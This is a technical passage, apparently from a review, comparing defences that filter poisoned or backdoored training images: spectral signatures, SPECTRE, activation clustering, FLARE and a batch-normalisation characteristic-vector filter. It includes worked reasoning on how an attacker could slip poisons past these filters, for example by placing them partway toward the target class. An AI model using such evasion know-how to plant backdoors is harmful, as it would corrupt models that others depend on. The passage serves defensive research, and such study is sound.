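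The condition is sufficient but not necessary. In the worked example, $\sigma^2$ is 3, so the theorem requires a distance of about 19, but the method finds the poisons at 10. The defender knows neither $D$ nor the cut-off and can't check the condition, so they instead choose an upper limit on the number of poisons and remove 1.5 times that many examples from each class. On CIFAR-10, a limit of 250 means removing 375 images from each of the ten classes, or 3,750 in total, of which at least 3,500 are clean.

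Tran and colleagues stamped a pixel, an X or an L on CIFAR-10 images and trained a ResNet on the poisoned dataset. In 18 attacks with 250 poisons each, the filter left seven or fewer in 14 of them and 57 in the worst case. With 500 poisons, it never left more than seven. Even with 57 poisons left, retraining cut the attack success rate from 74% to 2%, close to the 1.2% of a network trained on clean data. They also merged cats and dogs into a single "pets" class to increase the variance of the clean data, and the filter still removed every stamped car labelled "pets".

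The same calculation on raw pixels failed. Tran and colleagues argue that training creates the separation, because the mark alone predicts the label and the network therefore learns to amplify it. Their results fit this account. The attack with 57 surviving poisons also had the lowest success rate before filtering, so the network had probably learned that backdoor least well.

### SPECTRE

Hayase, Kong and colleagues (2021), in *SPECTRE*, found that spectral signatures often missed smaller attacks. They added a single-pixel trigger to images of trucks and labelled them "deer". With 500 poisoned images, filtering with spectral signatures cut the attack success rate from 94% to 0.4%. With 250, the rate only fell from 89% to 88%. With 125, it rose from 63% to 83%, because the filter removed clean deer images, which increased the poisoned images' share of the class.

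The cause was the one in the worked example. The poisons were separate from the clean images, but in a direction of low variance, while clean images varied more in others. SPECTRE therefore rescales the features so that clean examples vary equally in every direction, which is called whitening. If $\hat\mu$ and $\hat\Sigma$ are estimates of the clean examples' average and covariance (their variances in all directions), the rescaled features are

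$$z_i=\hat\Sigma^{-1/2}\big(\phi(x_i)-\hat\mu\big).$$

In the example with poisons at distance 3, this divides one coordinate by 1 and the other by $\sqrt3$. Clean variance becomes 1 in both directions. The poisons raise the variance to 1.43 in the direction that separates them from the clean examples, so that is now the direction of greatest variance. The two groups still overlap. If both follow bell curves, removing 7.5% of the class, 1.5 times the number of poisons, would catch about three-quarters of the poisons.

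The defender doesn't know which examples are clean, so they have to estimate the clean covariance from mixed data. The ordinary covariance includes the variance that the poisons add, so dividing by it would shrink the variance along the poisons' direction to 1, as it does in every other direction. Hayase and colleagues instead use a robust estimator, which limits the influence of a small corrupted share of the data. In the attack with 125 poisons, their filter caught none without whitening, 51 with the ordinary covariance and 124 with the robust one.

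SPECTRE also changes the score. Let $S$ be the average of $z_iz_i^\top$ over the class, $\|S\|$ its largest variance in any direction, and $I$ the identity matrix. The score is

$$\tau_i=\frac{z_i^\top Q\,z_i}{\operatorname{tr}(Q)},\qquad Q=\exp\!\left(\frac{\alpha\,(S-I)}{\|S\|-1}\right).$$

At $\alpha=0$, the score counts all directions equally, as centroid distance does. As $\alpha$ grows, it gives more weight to the directions with the most excess variance, and in the limit it uses only the top one, as spectral signatures do. Hayase and colleagues set $\alpha=4$, which left none of 500 single-pixel poisons, compared with 3 at $\alpha=0$ and 118 in the limit.

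Like spectral signatures, SPECTRE takes its features from a network that the defender trained on the suspect data. It reduces them to a few dozen dimensions before whitening, and chooses the number of dimensions and the class to clean that give the highest average score. It identified the attacker's label in every attack that succeeded more than a third of the time.

The attacker can also spread the poisons over several directions. Hayase and colleagues tested this by dividing the stamped trucks into three groups, each with a different pixel, and putting all three pixels on the test images. With 500 poisons, the attack still succeeded 97% of the time after filtering with spectral signatures, but never after filtering with SPECTRE. On one clean-label backdoor with 125 poisons, spectral signatures caught one poison, while SPECTRE caught all of them.

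The robust estimate needs a lot of data, though. Its guarantee assumes that clean features follow a multidimensional bell curve, and the number of examples it requires grows with the square of the number of dimensions. The CIFAR-10 networks had 4,096 features and there were only 5,000 images per class, so SPECTRE reduces the dimensions first. With only 50 ships in a fine-tuning set, even a reduction to ten dimensions leaves a covariance with 55 separate numbers to estimate.

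### Activation clustering

In *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018) divide each class into two groups instead of ranking its members. They reason that a backdoored network uses ship features to classify a real ship as a ship, but uses truck features and the mark to classify a stamped truck as a ship, and that this difference should be visible in the last hidden layer.

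The defender again trains a network on the suspect data first. They collect the last hidden layer's outputs for each class and reduce them to ten dimensions with independent component analysis, which looks for directions along which the outputs vary independently. They then run 2-means clustering, which starts with two centres, assigns each example to the nearer one, moves each centre to the average of its examples, and repeats the last two steps until nothing changes.

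Because 2-means divides every class in two, poisoned or not, the defender needs a way to judge the clusters. Chen and colleagues propose three:

- Compare the sizes. Clean classes in their tests split somewhere between 50/50 and 70/30, and poisoned ones usually split close to the true share of poisons. A cluster smaller than the largest plausible share of poisons is suspect.
- Calculate a silhouette score, which measures how much closer each example is to its own cluster than to the other. Clean classes scored at most 0.11 and most poisoned ones at least 0.15, but two poisoned classes scored 0.09 and 0.10.
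- Train a new network without the suspect cluster and use it to classify that cluster. If most of the "ships" come back as trucks, they are poisons. This was the most reliable test, but it takes another training run.

When 10% of each class in MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, was poisoned, clustering sorted 99.97% of the examples correctly, compared with 58.6% when it was run on raw pixels. It made no errors on a set of traffic signs or on film reviews. In the reviews, the trigger was a made-up signature at the end of a positive review labelled "negative". Merging the digits 7, 8 and 9 into one class hardly affected the results.

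2-means has the same difficulty with small groups of poisons as spectral signatures. It looks for the split that most reduces the average squared distance to the centres. In the worked example, separating the poisons at distance 10 reduces it by 4.75, while cutting the clean examples in half along their widest direction, where the variance is 3, reduces it by about 1.9 if they follow a bell curve, so the algorithm separates the poisons. At distance 3, separating them reduces it by only 0.43, so the algorithm cuts the clean examples in half and leaves the poisons scattered over both clusters. Independent component analysis usually rescales the data first, which changes these numbers but not the outcome in either case.

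Hayase and colleagues found that clustering failed against their single-pixel attacks. With 500 poisoned examples, the model still gave 82% of triggered images the attacker's label after filtering, even though the researchers had told the filter which of the two clusters to remove examples from.

### FLARE

Spectral signatures, SPECTRE and activation clustering each use one layer, and they work best when a backdoor leads to a single label. In an all-to-all attack, the attacker instead stamps images of every class and changes each label to the next class in the list. *FLARE* (Hou, Luo and colleagues, 2024) found that the layer where poisoned images stand apart from clean ones varies in such attacks. For a simple stamp, they stood apart in an early or middle layer, and the separation had faded by the later layers.

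FLARE uses every hidden layer of a network trained on the poisoned data. Each layer produces a set of two-dimensional grids, called channels, that record where in the image the layer responds. During training, the batch normalisation step stores the usual mean and variance of each channel. FLARE calculates how likely each value in a channel is under a bell curve with that mean and variance, and keeps only the least likely value. An image's representation is the list of these values, one for each channel in every layer.

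It then compresses the representations and clusters the entire dataset at once, without using labels. The clustering algorithm gradually raises the density that a group needs in order to count as a cluster, so that loose clusters break apart and tight ones survive. FLARE defines a cluster's stability as

$$\kappa=\lambda_{\text{end}}-\lambda_{\text{start}},$$

where $\lambda_{\text{start}}$ is the density at which the cluster first appears and $\lambda_{\text{end}}$ the density at which it breaks up. It splits the data in two and removes the more stable half of the split, because poisons that share a trigger should pack together more tightly than clean images of many different things. The last few layers pull clean images apart by class, so FLARE drops layers from the end, one at a time, until the larger cluster holds together.

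On CIFAR-10, FLARE found more than 95% of the poisons in 21 of 22 attacks and removed almost no clean images. Activation clustering found more than 90% in six of the eight single-label attacks, but less than 1% in each of the 14 attacks that were not single-label. It also missed every poison in a single-label Blended attack, which mixes a faint pattern into the whole image instead of stamping a corner. Hou and colleagues poisoned 10% of the whole dataset, so about half of the attacker's class was poisoned in single-label attacks, and cluster size was a poor guide to which cluster to remove.

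### The same filters with a frozen encoder

All four methods take their features from a network that has already learned from the poisons. So do more recent applications, such as *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025), in which the defender first trains a model of program code on the suspect data. A developer who wants to filter a dataset before fine-tuning has only the pretrained encoder, which has not been trained on the trigger and so has not learned to amplify it.

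Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested this setting in *Secure Transfer Learning*. They pretrained a ResNet-18 encoder without labels on STL-10, a set of photographs similar to CIFAR-10. They then froze the encoder and trained a three-layer head on poisoned CIFAR-10 data. Poisons made up 20% of the class with the attacker's label. The two attacks were BadNets, which stamps a small patch on each image, and Blended. The filters used features from the head's second-to-last layer.

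| Filter | BadNets: poisons removed | Clean images removed | Attack success rate | Blended: poisons removed | Clean images removed | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 92.2% | – | – | 89.1% |
| Activation clustering | 71.9% | 5.6% | 76.0% | 0% | 6.9% | 82.5% |
| Spectral signatures | 49.8% | 37.2% | 59.2% | 64.5% | 36.8% | 39.2% |
| SPECTRE | 22.2% | 37.9% | 74.8% | 29.4% | 37.7% | 68.6% |

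None of the filters came close to stopping either attack. Spectral signatures did best, but lowered the model's accuracy on clean images from 85% to 78%, and SPECTRE lowered it to about 76%. Two newer detectors, which were given 1,000 images known to be clean, also failed. One found no poisons, and the second found 32% of them in one attack and 23% in the other.

The large losses of clean data come from the quota. The percentages match a dataset of 50,000 images with 1,250 poisons and a quota of 1,875 images from each of the ten classes. If 1,250 poisons make up 20% of a class, the class has 6,250 images, and removing 1,875 at random would catch 30% of the poisons. Spectral signatures did better than this, while SPECTRE did no better than chance. Hayase and colleagues designed SPECTRE to clean only the class it identifies as attacked, which would have spared most of the clean images but would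 not have found more poisons.

Activation clustering left about 350 of the BadNets poisons and spectral signatures left about 630, yet the attack succeeded more often after activation clustering. The remaining 350 were evidently enough for the attack to work. Spectral signatures may have removed the poisons with the most influence on the head, since those with extreme features score highest. Zhang and colleagues do not discuss this difference.

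They say the filters fail because, with a frozen encoder, the features these filters use are only a linear transformation of the encoder's output. This can stretch or rotate the feature space, but it cannot separate two groups that overlap in it. They support this explanation with two-dimensional plots of the features, which showed a clear boundary between poisons and clean images when they trained the whole network on the poisoned data. The boundary blurred or disappeared when they trained only the head. They conclude that a defender should instead look for examples that are almost certainly clean, and they build a sifting method on that idea.

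This explanation agrees with what Tran and colleagues found about raw pixels and weak backdoors, but it probably doesn't explain every number in the table. Activation clustering also missed all the Blended poisons in Hou and colleagues' test, where the whole network had trained on them, so the frozen encoder may not be the reason it missed them here. It could also matter which classes the poisoned images come from. A pretrained encoder should place a stamped truck near other trucks, even if its label is "ship". If the attacker stamps images from many classes, the poisons scatter across feature space and don't form one strong direction or one compact cluster.

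Zhang and colleagues tested only backdoors, and their attacker did not know the encoder. In a triggerless attack on a known encoder, the attacker deliberately moves the poisons in feature space, so the separation doesn't depend on training. Bullseye polytope places the average of the poisons at the frog, so $D$ is the distance from the average clean ship to the frog. If 5 of the 50 ships are poisons, they add $0.09D^2$ to the variance in that direction.

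The obstacle is the small number of images. For real samples rather than ideal distributions, the guarantee of Tran and colleagues requires $D^2\ge10\sigma^2/a$ and a number of examples proportional to the number of features divided by the share of poisons. With 512 features and 10% poisons, that ratio is 5,120. Fifty images can vary in at most 49 independent directions out of 512, and the one with the greatest variance may reflect only which ships happen to be in the dataset.

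## Characteristic vectors built from batch-normalisation statistics

Fifty images of ships are too few to show how ships vary in 512 directions, but they give a fairly accurate average. Its random error is only about a seventh of the spread of the individual images. The filter that De Gaspari and colleagues presented in 2024 at ESORICS, a European computer-security conference, relies on class averages. It describes every image by a long list of statistics, called its characteristic vector, and computes the same statistics for each labelled class as a whole. It then removes any image that is closer to another class than to its own.

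### What batch normalisation records

In a convolutional network, the type used in most poisoning experiments, each channel is a grid of responses to one pattern, such as rippled blue. During training, every change to an early layer changes the inputs to later layers, which then have to readjust. Ioffe and Szegedy (2015) reduced this problem in *Batch Normalization* by rescaling each channel to a standard range. With this step and some matching changes to the training settings, their network reached the accuracy of an existing image classifier in one-fourteenth of the training steps.

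Training handles images in small groups, or batches. For a value $a$ in some channel, the batch-normalisation layer computes

$$\hat a=\frac{a-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\delta}},\qquad \text{output}=s\,\hat a+t,$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ are the mean and variance of that channel over every position in every image of the batch. A batch of 100 images with 8-by-8 grids gives 6,400 values for each channel. The small constant $\delta$ prevents division by zero, and the network learns the scale $s$ and the shift $t$ along with its other weights.

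A trained network should give the same output for an image regardless of what else is in the batch. The layer therefore keeps running averages of $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ during training and uses these fixed values afterwards. As a result, a downloaded pretrained network with batch normalisation includes the mean and variance of each channel over its training data.

### From the whole training set to a single class

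Yin, Molchanov and colleagues (2019), in *Dreaming to Distill*, showed how much information these stored numbers contain. Their method, DeepInversion, makes images resembling a network's training data without access to any of that data. It starts from random noise and adjusts the pixels until the network assigns the image to a chosen class. A second term in the loss pulls the channel statistics of the artificial images $\hat x$ towards the stored ones:

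$$\mathcal{R}(\hat x)=\sum_{l}\big\|\mu_l(\hat x)-\mu_l^{\text{stored}}\big\|+\sum_{l}\big\|\sigma_l^2(\hat x)-\sigma_l^{2,\text{stored}}\big\| .$$

The sums run over the layers. To test the images, Yin and colleagues trained a new ResNet-18 on them alone, using the original network's outputs as targets. Adding the second term raised the new network's accuracy on real CIFAR-10 test images from 30% to 91%, close to the original network's 95%.

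De Gaspari and colleagues cite Yin and colleagues' work as evidence that batch-normalisation layers can characterise the different classes in a dataset. This goes a little further than the original work, where the stored statistics cover all classes together and a separate classification loss specifies the chosen class. Computing the statistics for one class at a time is an additional step.

Research on dataset distillation, which compresses a large dataset into a few artificial images, also uses batch-normalisation statistics for each class. *Are Large-scale Soft Labels Necessary for Large-scale Dataset Distillation?* (2024) points out that ordinary batch-normalisation layers do not store statistics by class, so researchers must track them during training or compute them afterwards with a pretrained model. In *Soft Label Pruning and Quantization for Large-Scale Dataset Distillation*, Xiao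 and He (2026) generated images to match these class statistics and found more variety within each class. The average similarity between two images of a class fell from 0.84 to 0.79, compared with 0.70 for real photographs. They also changed how they grouped the images in batches, so the class statistics may not account for all of the improvement.

*Revisiting Batch Normalization For Practical Domain Adaptation* (2016) proposes instead that a network's weights store information about labels, while its batch-normalisation statistics store information about the domain, meaning the general type of image. This need not conflict with the filter. The stored statistics average over all classes, which hides most of the differences between them. But if a channel responds to water, its mean will be higher over a set of ships than over a set of frogs, and a defender can see this difference by computing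 the two means separately.

### Building the vectors

The defender passes each image $x$ of the fine-tuning set through the frozen encoder. At batch-normalisation layer $i$, channel $c$ has a grid of $M_i$ values $a_{i,c,p}(x)$, one for each position $p$. The defender records their mean and variance:

$$\mu_{i,c}(x)=\frac{1}{M_i}\sum_{p}a_{i,c,p}(x),\qquad \sigma^2_{i,c}(x)=\frac{1}{M_i}\sum_{p}\big(a_{i,c,p}(x)-\mu_{i,c}(x)\big)^2 .$$

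The characteristic vector contains these numbers for all channels and layers. A standard ResNet-18 has 20 batch-normalisation layers with 4,800 channels in total, so the vector has 9,600 numbers per image, compared with the 512 features that go to the head.

The mean measures how strongly the channel responds overall, and the variance measures how unevenly it responds across the image. A grid of 2, 2, 2, 2 and a grid of 0, 0, 0, 8 both have a mean of 2, but their variances are 0 and 12. Neither number depends on where in the image the response occurs, so moving a ship from the left to the right barely changes them.

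The encoder should keep normalising with its stored statistics during these passes, because otherwise an image's values would depend on the other images in its batch.

For each label $y$, the defender then computes the same statistics over the set $X_y$ of all images with that label. The values $\mu_i(X_y)$ and $\sigma_i^2(X_y)$ at every layer $i$ form the centroid for that class. The defender does not know which images are poisons, so the calculation for the ship class includes them.

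The pooled mean is simply the average of the individual means, but the pooled variance is not the average of the individual variances. Suppose a channel has only two positions, with the values 1 and 3 in one image and 5 and 7 in another. Each image has a variance of 1. Together, the four values have a mean of 4 and a variance of $(9+1+1+9)/4=5$. The additional 4 comes from the difference between the two images' means, 2 and 6. For $n$ images $x_j$, each channel follows the rule

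$$\sigma^2(X_y)=\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n}\sigma^2(x_j)+\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n}\big(\mu(x_j)-\mu(X_y)\big)^2 .$$

With this rule, a single pass through the encoder is enough, because the individual vectors contain everything needed for the centroids.

A single image has no second sum, so its variances are usually smaller than the pooled ones, and the centroid is therefore not a typical member of its class. If a share $a$ of the class is poisoned and the poisons' average response in a channel differs from that of the clean images by $D$, the pooled variance grows by a further $a(1-a)D^2$, the same expression that governs spectral signatures. This can make the variance part of the ship centroid a poorer match for both poisons and clean ships.

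### Comparing an image with each class

The distance between an image and a class is a weighted sum over the layers:

$$d(x,y)=\sum_{i}\gamma_i\Big(\beta\,\operatorname{dist}\big(\mu_i(x),\mu_i(X_y)\big)+(1-\beta)\,\operatorname{dist}\big(\sigma_i^2(x),\sigma_i^2(X_y)\big)\Big),$$

$$\operatorname{dist}(A,B)=1-\frac{A\cdot B}{\|A\|\,\|B\|}.$$

The weight $\gamma_i$ sets how much layer $i$ counts, and $\beta$ sets the balance between means and variances. (Ioffe and Szegedy use the same two letters for the learned scale and shift, which are unrelated to these weights.) The function $\operatorname{dist}$ is the cosine distance, which is 0 when two vectors point in the same direction, regardless of their lengths, and 1 when they are at right angles.

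The filter assigns each image to the class with the nearest centroid,

$$y_j^r=\arg\min_{y}\ d(x_j,y),$$

and keeps the image only if $y_j^r$ is the label it came with. De Gaspari and colleagues call $y_j^r$ the "real label", but it is only the filter's best guess, and the filter discards mismatched images instead of relabelling them.

For example, suppose there is one layer with two channels, and $\beta=0.5$. The ship centroid has means (4, 1) and variances (6, 2), and the frog centroid has means (1, 4) and variances (2, 6). An image labelled "ship" has means (2, 4) and variances (2, 5). Its cosine distances from the ship centroid are 0.349 for the means and 0.354 for the variances, or 0.35 overall. Its distances from the frog centroid are 0.024 and 0.002, or 0.01 overall. The filter removes the image because it is closer to the frog centroid.

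Like Deep k-NN, the method checks whether an image's label conflicts with its position, but it uses class averages instead of neighbours. The defender therefore does not have to choose $k$, remove a fixed number of images or guess the number of poisons, but does have to choose $\gamma$ and $\beta$. De Gaspari and colleagues do not give the values they used, and a defender without verified examples has no direct way to find good values.

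*Neural Mean Discrepancy for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Dong, Guo and colleagues, 2021) provides some indirect evidence. It uses channel means from every layer to detect images unlike those a network was trained on. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, the first five layers were enough to flag photographs of house numbers. CIFAR-100, which has similar images but different classes, required the deeper layers, and results kept improving as more layers were added. Telling ships from frogs also depends on content, so the deeper layers probably deserve more weight here too.

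The choice of $\beta$ may matter less. Dong and colleagues measured performance by the chance that a CIFAR-100 image would score as more foreign than a CIFAR-10 image. That chance was 95.4% with means, 95.3% with variances and 95.6% with both.

They also subtracted the network's stored mean from each channel first, a step not used for the characteristic vector. Suppose the channel means are (10, 2) for ships and (10, 1) for frogs. The first channel is large in both, so the cosine distance between the classes is only 0.005. Subtracting an overall average of (10, 1.5) leaves (0, 0.5) and (0, −0.5), which point in opposite directions and have the maximum distance of 2. Without the subtraction, channels that respond strongly to everything can hide differences in the informative ones.

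### Approach to the target class

The centroid-distance filter and spectral signatures flag images that differ from the rest of their class. De Gaspari and colleagues instead look for convergence towards the target class, which is frog in the usual example. They argue that difference from the class is an unreliable sign because it depends on the type of attack and the perturbation budget, and because a large group of poisons shifts what is normal for the class. In their view, any successful attack has to push the poisons' channels towards the target class at every depth of the network.

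Suppose the images lie on a line, with the average ship at 0 and the average frog at 10. A filter based on departure from the class average would remove a ship at −8 early. The characteristic-vector filter keeps it because it is still nearer to the average ship than to the average frog, provided no other class is nearby. A poison at 8 is just as far from the average ship, but the characteristic-vector filter removes it because it is only 2 from the average frog.

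The attack requires less than De Gaspari and colleagues suggest. When the victim trains only the head, the outcome depends only on the final features. The attacker has to change some earlier activations to change those features, but the attack formulas don't require the earlier statistics to resemble a frog's. The attacks also target one photograph rather than the average frog, and in bullseye polytope only the average of the poisons' features has to match that photograph's features.

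Suppose the filter used straight-line distance between final features. The points nearer to the ship centroid than to any other centroid would form a region with flat sides, like the one a linear head labels "ship". As with the head, if this region contained all the poisons in a polytope attack, it would also contain the target frog. So if the target frog is outside the region, the filter is guaranteed to remove at least one poison.

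The argument does not cover the other poisons, and it does not apply exactly to a weighted cosine distance across many layers. It also fails if the attacker picks an unusual frog that already lies nearer to the ships, for example at 4 on the line, because poisons gathered around that frog would pass the filter.

### How poisons move the centroid

As in the centroid-distance filter, the poisons pull the ship centroid towards themselves. The next example uses the same line, with 50 clean ships at 0, 50 frogs at 10, and the attacker's poisons, labelled "ship", all at one point. It is idealised and is not a result from De Gaspari and colleagues, whose distance covers thousands of channels.

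| Poisons added | Their position | Ship centroid | Poison to ship centroid | Poison to frog centroid | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 10 | 5.83 | 4.17 | 0 | Removed |
| 70 | 7 | 4.08 | 2.92 | 3 | Kept |
| 5 | 7 | 0.64 | 6.36 | 3 | Removed |

In the top row, the poisons outnumber the real ships and move the centroid more than halfway to the frogs, yet every poison is still nearer to the frogs than to that centroid. Adding more poisons would not help the attacker, because the centroid stays short of 10 as long as the class contains some real ships at 0. Deep k-NN fails in the same situation because 70 poisons outvote 50 frogs.

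The middle row shows an easier way past the filter. Seventy poisons placed only seven-tenths of the way to the frogs move the centroid enough that they are slightly nearer to it than to the frogs, so the filter keeps them all. Five poisons at the same point barely move the centroid, and the filter removes them.

For any share $a$ of poisons in the ship class and any distance $D$ between the clean ships and the frogs, the ship centroid is at $ap$ when the poisons are at $p$. The filter removes them if $D-p<p-ap$, which means

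$$p>\frac{D}{2-a}.$$

The cut-off is halfway, at 5 on the line, when poisons are very rare, and it rises to 5.24 with 5 poisons in 55 and 7.06 with 70 in 120. If the attacker could alter every ship, $a$ would be 1, the centroid would coincide with the poisons, and all of them would pass unless they reached the frogs. The filter therefore catches the poisons from a large budget only if they are close to the target class. The target image and the head determine whether an attack still works when the poisons are seven-tenths of the way to the frogs.

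Moving the centroid also makes the filter remove clean images. With 70 poisons at 10, the dividing point between ships and frogs moves from 5 to 7.92, so the filter removes a slightly unusual frog at 7.5. If aeroplanes are at −10, the dividing point on that side moves from −5 to −2.08, and the filter removes a real ship at −3. Recomputing the centroids after the first round and filtering the original dataset again would keep both images, but De Gaspari and colleagues compute the centroids only once. A second round would not help against the poisons at 7, because the first round removes none of them.

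An attacker who knows the encoder, as the threat model assumes, could aim for this middle ground deliberately. DeepInversion shows that someone with access to a network can adjust an image's pixels until its channel statistics approach chosen values. A poisoner could add a similar term to the attack's objective to keep the statistics close to those of ships. This would probably work only to a limited extent, because the poisons' final features must still make the attack succeed, and in a ResNet those features are channel averages.

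### Encoders without batch normalisation

The filter as published needs an encoder with batch-normalisation layers. These layers are common in convolutional networks, but language models and many recent image encoders are transformers, which mainly use layer normalisation or a simplified form of it, according to *Transformers without Normalization* (2025).

DeepInversion has the same restriction. Its statistics term cannot be used with vision transformers or even with some convolutional networks (*Plug-In Inversion*, 2022). *MimiQ* (2024) explains that this is because layer normalisation computes a new mean and variance from each input and stores no statistics from the training data.

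The restriction is less fundamental for characteristic vectors. DeepInversion needs the stored statistics because it has no data, but the filter computes all its statistics from the fine-tuning set. It uses the batch-normalisation layers only as places to measure, and in principle a defender could measure the channels at any layer.

The means and variances that layer normalisation computes in a vision transformer cannot be used directly in the characteristic vector. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and represents each patch by a list of features. Layer normalisation computes one mean and one variance across all the features of a patch, which mixes together the responses that the characteristic vector has to keep separate. The closer equivalent to batch-normalisation statistics treats each feature as a channel and each patch as a position, and computes the mean and variance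 of each feature over all the patches.

Dong and colleagues did this for the means of a vision transformer trained on CIFAR-10. They trained a small detector with CIFAR-100 as examples of foreign images and tested it on four other datasets. When set to accept 95% of CIFAR-10 images, it rejected between 89% and 99.8% of the foreign ones, about as well as with a ResNet. *InvCoSS* (2025) also records feature means and variances from a vision transformer, and uses them in place of batch-normalisation statistics to generate artificial medical images.

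Neither work deals with poisoned data, and there appears to be no published test of characteristic vectors with layer normalisation. The results of Dong and colleagues are encouraging but come from an easier problem. Their detector learned to distinguish CIFAR-10 images from photographs in another dataset using labelled examples of both, and these differ much more visibly than an altered ship differs from an ordinary one.

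Whatever its architecture, the encoder must already separate the classes for the centroids to be useful. De Gaspari and colleagues make their claims for a "robustly trained" feature extractor. A developer training a network from scratch has no such encoder at the start, so the method is limited to transfer learning. De Gaspari and colleagues suggest an iterative version for training from scratch as future work.

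### Labels, unusual clean images and backdoors

The filter cannot measure how close poisons come to a class that is missing from the dataset. If the target is a photograph of a flower and none of the ten classes contains flowers, the poisons move towards a part of the space that has no centroid. The filter then removes them only if they happen to come nearer to the frogs, say, than to the ships.

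The filter also needs mostly correct labels. Han and colleagues argue that filters that rely on labels suit clean-label attacks but have no advantage once an attacker manipulates the labels. This seems too strong when only a few labels are wrong, since a frog labelled "ship" would be easy to catch because it lies near the frog centroid. The objection does hold when many labels are wrong. For example, if an attacker swapped the labels of half the frogs and half the ships, the two centroids would be in the same place.

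The filter routinely removes clean images that resemble another class, even when nobody has attacked the dataset. For example, if frogs are at 10 and ships follow a bell curve around 0 with a standard deviation of 3, about 5% of the ships lie beyond 5, nearer to the frogs, and the filter removes all of them.

Classes made up of two distinct kinds are a harder case. Suppose half the ships are sailing boats at 0 and half are container ships at 16. The class centroid is then at 8. The container ships are 8 from it but only 6 from the frogs, so the filter removes half the class. Deep k-NN would keep the container ships as long as $k$ was not too large, because their nearest neighbours are other container ships.

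De Gaspari and colleagues designed the filter for triggerless attacks, and its central idea does not extend to all backdoors, though some backdoor poisons do lie near another class. For example, a stamped frog labelled "ship" does so if the stamp has little effect on the encoder. The hidden-trigger backdoor also moves its altered ships towards stamped images of another class.

Other clean-label backdoors don't need to move images towards another class. *Narcissus* (Zeng, Pan and colleagues, 2022) alters only images from the attacker's target class, and designs the trigger to point "towards the inside" of that class. On Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs, altering 0.05% of the data was enough to make the trained model assign the target class to about 86% of test images with the trigger. On the line, such a trigger would leave an altered ship near 0 or move it further from the frogs,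 so the filter would keep it.

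## What the tests of characteristic vectors found

De Gaspari and colleagues tested their filter against three triggerless attacks: feature collision, bullseye polytope and gradient matching. In the usual ship and frog setup, they trained the encoder on 4,800 CIFAR-10 images per class and used 50 others per class for fine-tuning. They repeated each attack for 30 frog photographs in neither set.

The tests covered four encoder architectures (ResNet-18, ResNet-50, MobileNetV2 and DenseNet-121) and perturbation budgets from 10/255 to 30/255. The encoder stayed frozen while the head trained for 60 passes through the data.

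De Gaspari and colleagues counted only attacks that succeeded without a filter, so the success rate without a filter is 100% by design. This separates the quality of the filter from the strength of the attack, which depends heavily on training details. For example, Schwarzschild and colleagues found that randomly flipping and cropping the training images cut the success rate of the convex polytope attack from 88% to 19%.

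The design may also slightly overstate how well the filters work. An attack that succeeds once can fail when the developer retrains from a new random start, and that failure would be counted as the filter's success. A control that removed images at random would have measured this effect, but De Gaspari and colleagues did not include one.

### Results at a 14% poison budget

The main comparison is between characteristic vectors, Deep k-NN and spectral signatures, at a poison budget of 14%. The table gives averages over the four encoders. A head trained only on clean data had an average accuracy of 89.6%.

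| Attack | Characteristic vectors: attack success rate | Test accuracy | Deep k-NN: attack success rate | Test accuracy | Spectral signatures: attack success rate | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 2.9% | 89.6% | 8.4% | 89.5% | 2.9% | 85.1% |
| Bullseye polytope | 4.2% | 89.6% | 66.1% | 87.4% | 55.4% | 67.0% |
| Gradient matching | 4.0% | 89.6% | 47.7% | 87.4% | 66.0% | 64.6% |

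Characteristic vectors had little advantage over the older filters against feature collision, the weakest attack. Spectral signatures stopped as many attacks but lowered accuracy by 4.5 points, and Deep k-NN stopped nearly as many. Against the two stronger types of attack, the older filters failed to stop about half of the attempts or more.

Characteristic vectors also gave steadier results than Deep k-NN. Across the twelve combinations of attack and encoder, the attack success rate never exceeded 6.8%. With Deep k-NN, the bullseye polytope attack succeeded 30% of the time on MobileNetV2 and 99% on ResNet-50.

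The tests used few trials. For three of the four encoders, the success rates for bullseye polytope correspond to whole numbers of attacks out of 90, which fits 30 target images at three perturbation budgets. The 5.6% for ResNet-18 would then be five attacks, with a standard error of about 2.4 points. The difference between 2.9% and 4.2% could therefore be due to chance, but the difference between 4% and 66% is too large for that.

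Spectral signatures reduced accuracy because the method discarded much of the clean data. With 70 poisons, it would usually remove 105 images from each class, more than most classes contained, so the version tested must have removed fewer.

De Gaspari and colleagues do not report how many poisons or clean images their own filter removed. The accuracy suggests that it removed few clean images, or few that mattered, but this evidence is indirect because a head trained on 450 images can be almost as accurate as one trained on 500.

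### Seventy poisons from fifty ships

A budget of 14% of 500 images is 70 images. All the poisons carry the label "ship", but the ship class has only 50 images, and the threat model lets the attacker alter images but not add any. De Gaspari and colleagues do not explain how 70 poisons fit in a class of 50.

The training set must have kept a good number of clean ships after filtering, because accuracy fell by only 0.1 points. If the attacker had altered all 50 ships and the filter had removed them, the head would have had no ships to learn from. It would then have misclassified every ship in the test set, and accuracy would have fallen by about nine points. The simplest explanation is that the researchers added the poisons to the 500 images. This is supported by an expression in the paper in which the head trains on the fine-tuning set together with the poisons.

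If so, 70 of the 120 images labelled "ship" (58%) were poisons. The attacker would then be stronger than a reader would expect from the "14%" figure, and would exceed the limits of the threat model.

It also gives Deep k-NN little chance of success, because the poisons outnumber the 50 frog images. The filter may even have removed the frog images, which would fit its loss of about two points of accuracy. De Gaspari and colleagues do not mention balancing the classes by copying frog images, which Deep k-NN's inventors proposed for small classes. They found that Deep k-NN was generally effective at lower poison budgets. The large gap in the table therefore applies to large poison budgets, and a developer who expects five poisons in 500 images has much less reason to prefer characteristic vectors.

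The poison budget was a demanding test of the characteristic-vector filter. In the previous section's one-dimensional example, 70 poisons pull the ship centroid so far that the filter removes only those more than seven-tenths of the way to the frogs. The standard attacks' low success rates suggest that they move most of their poisons a long way.

### Distance plots and failed poisons

De Gaspari and colleagues examined this movement in ResNet-18. For each attack, they took 200 poisoned ship images and 200 clean ones and plotted how far each image's characteristic vector was from the ship centroid. The poisoned images' vectors were farther away than the clean ones', with little overlap.

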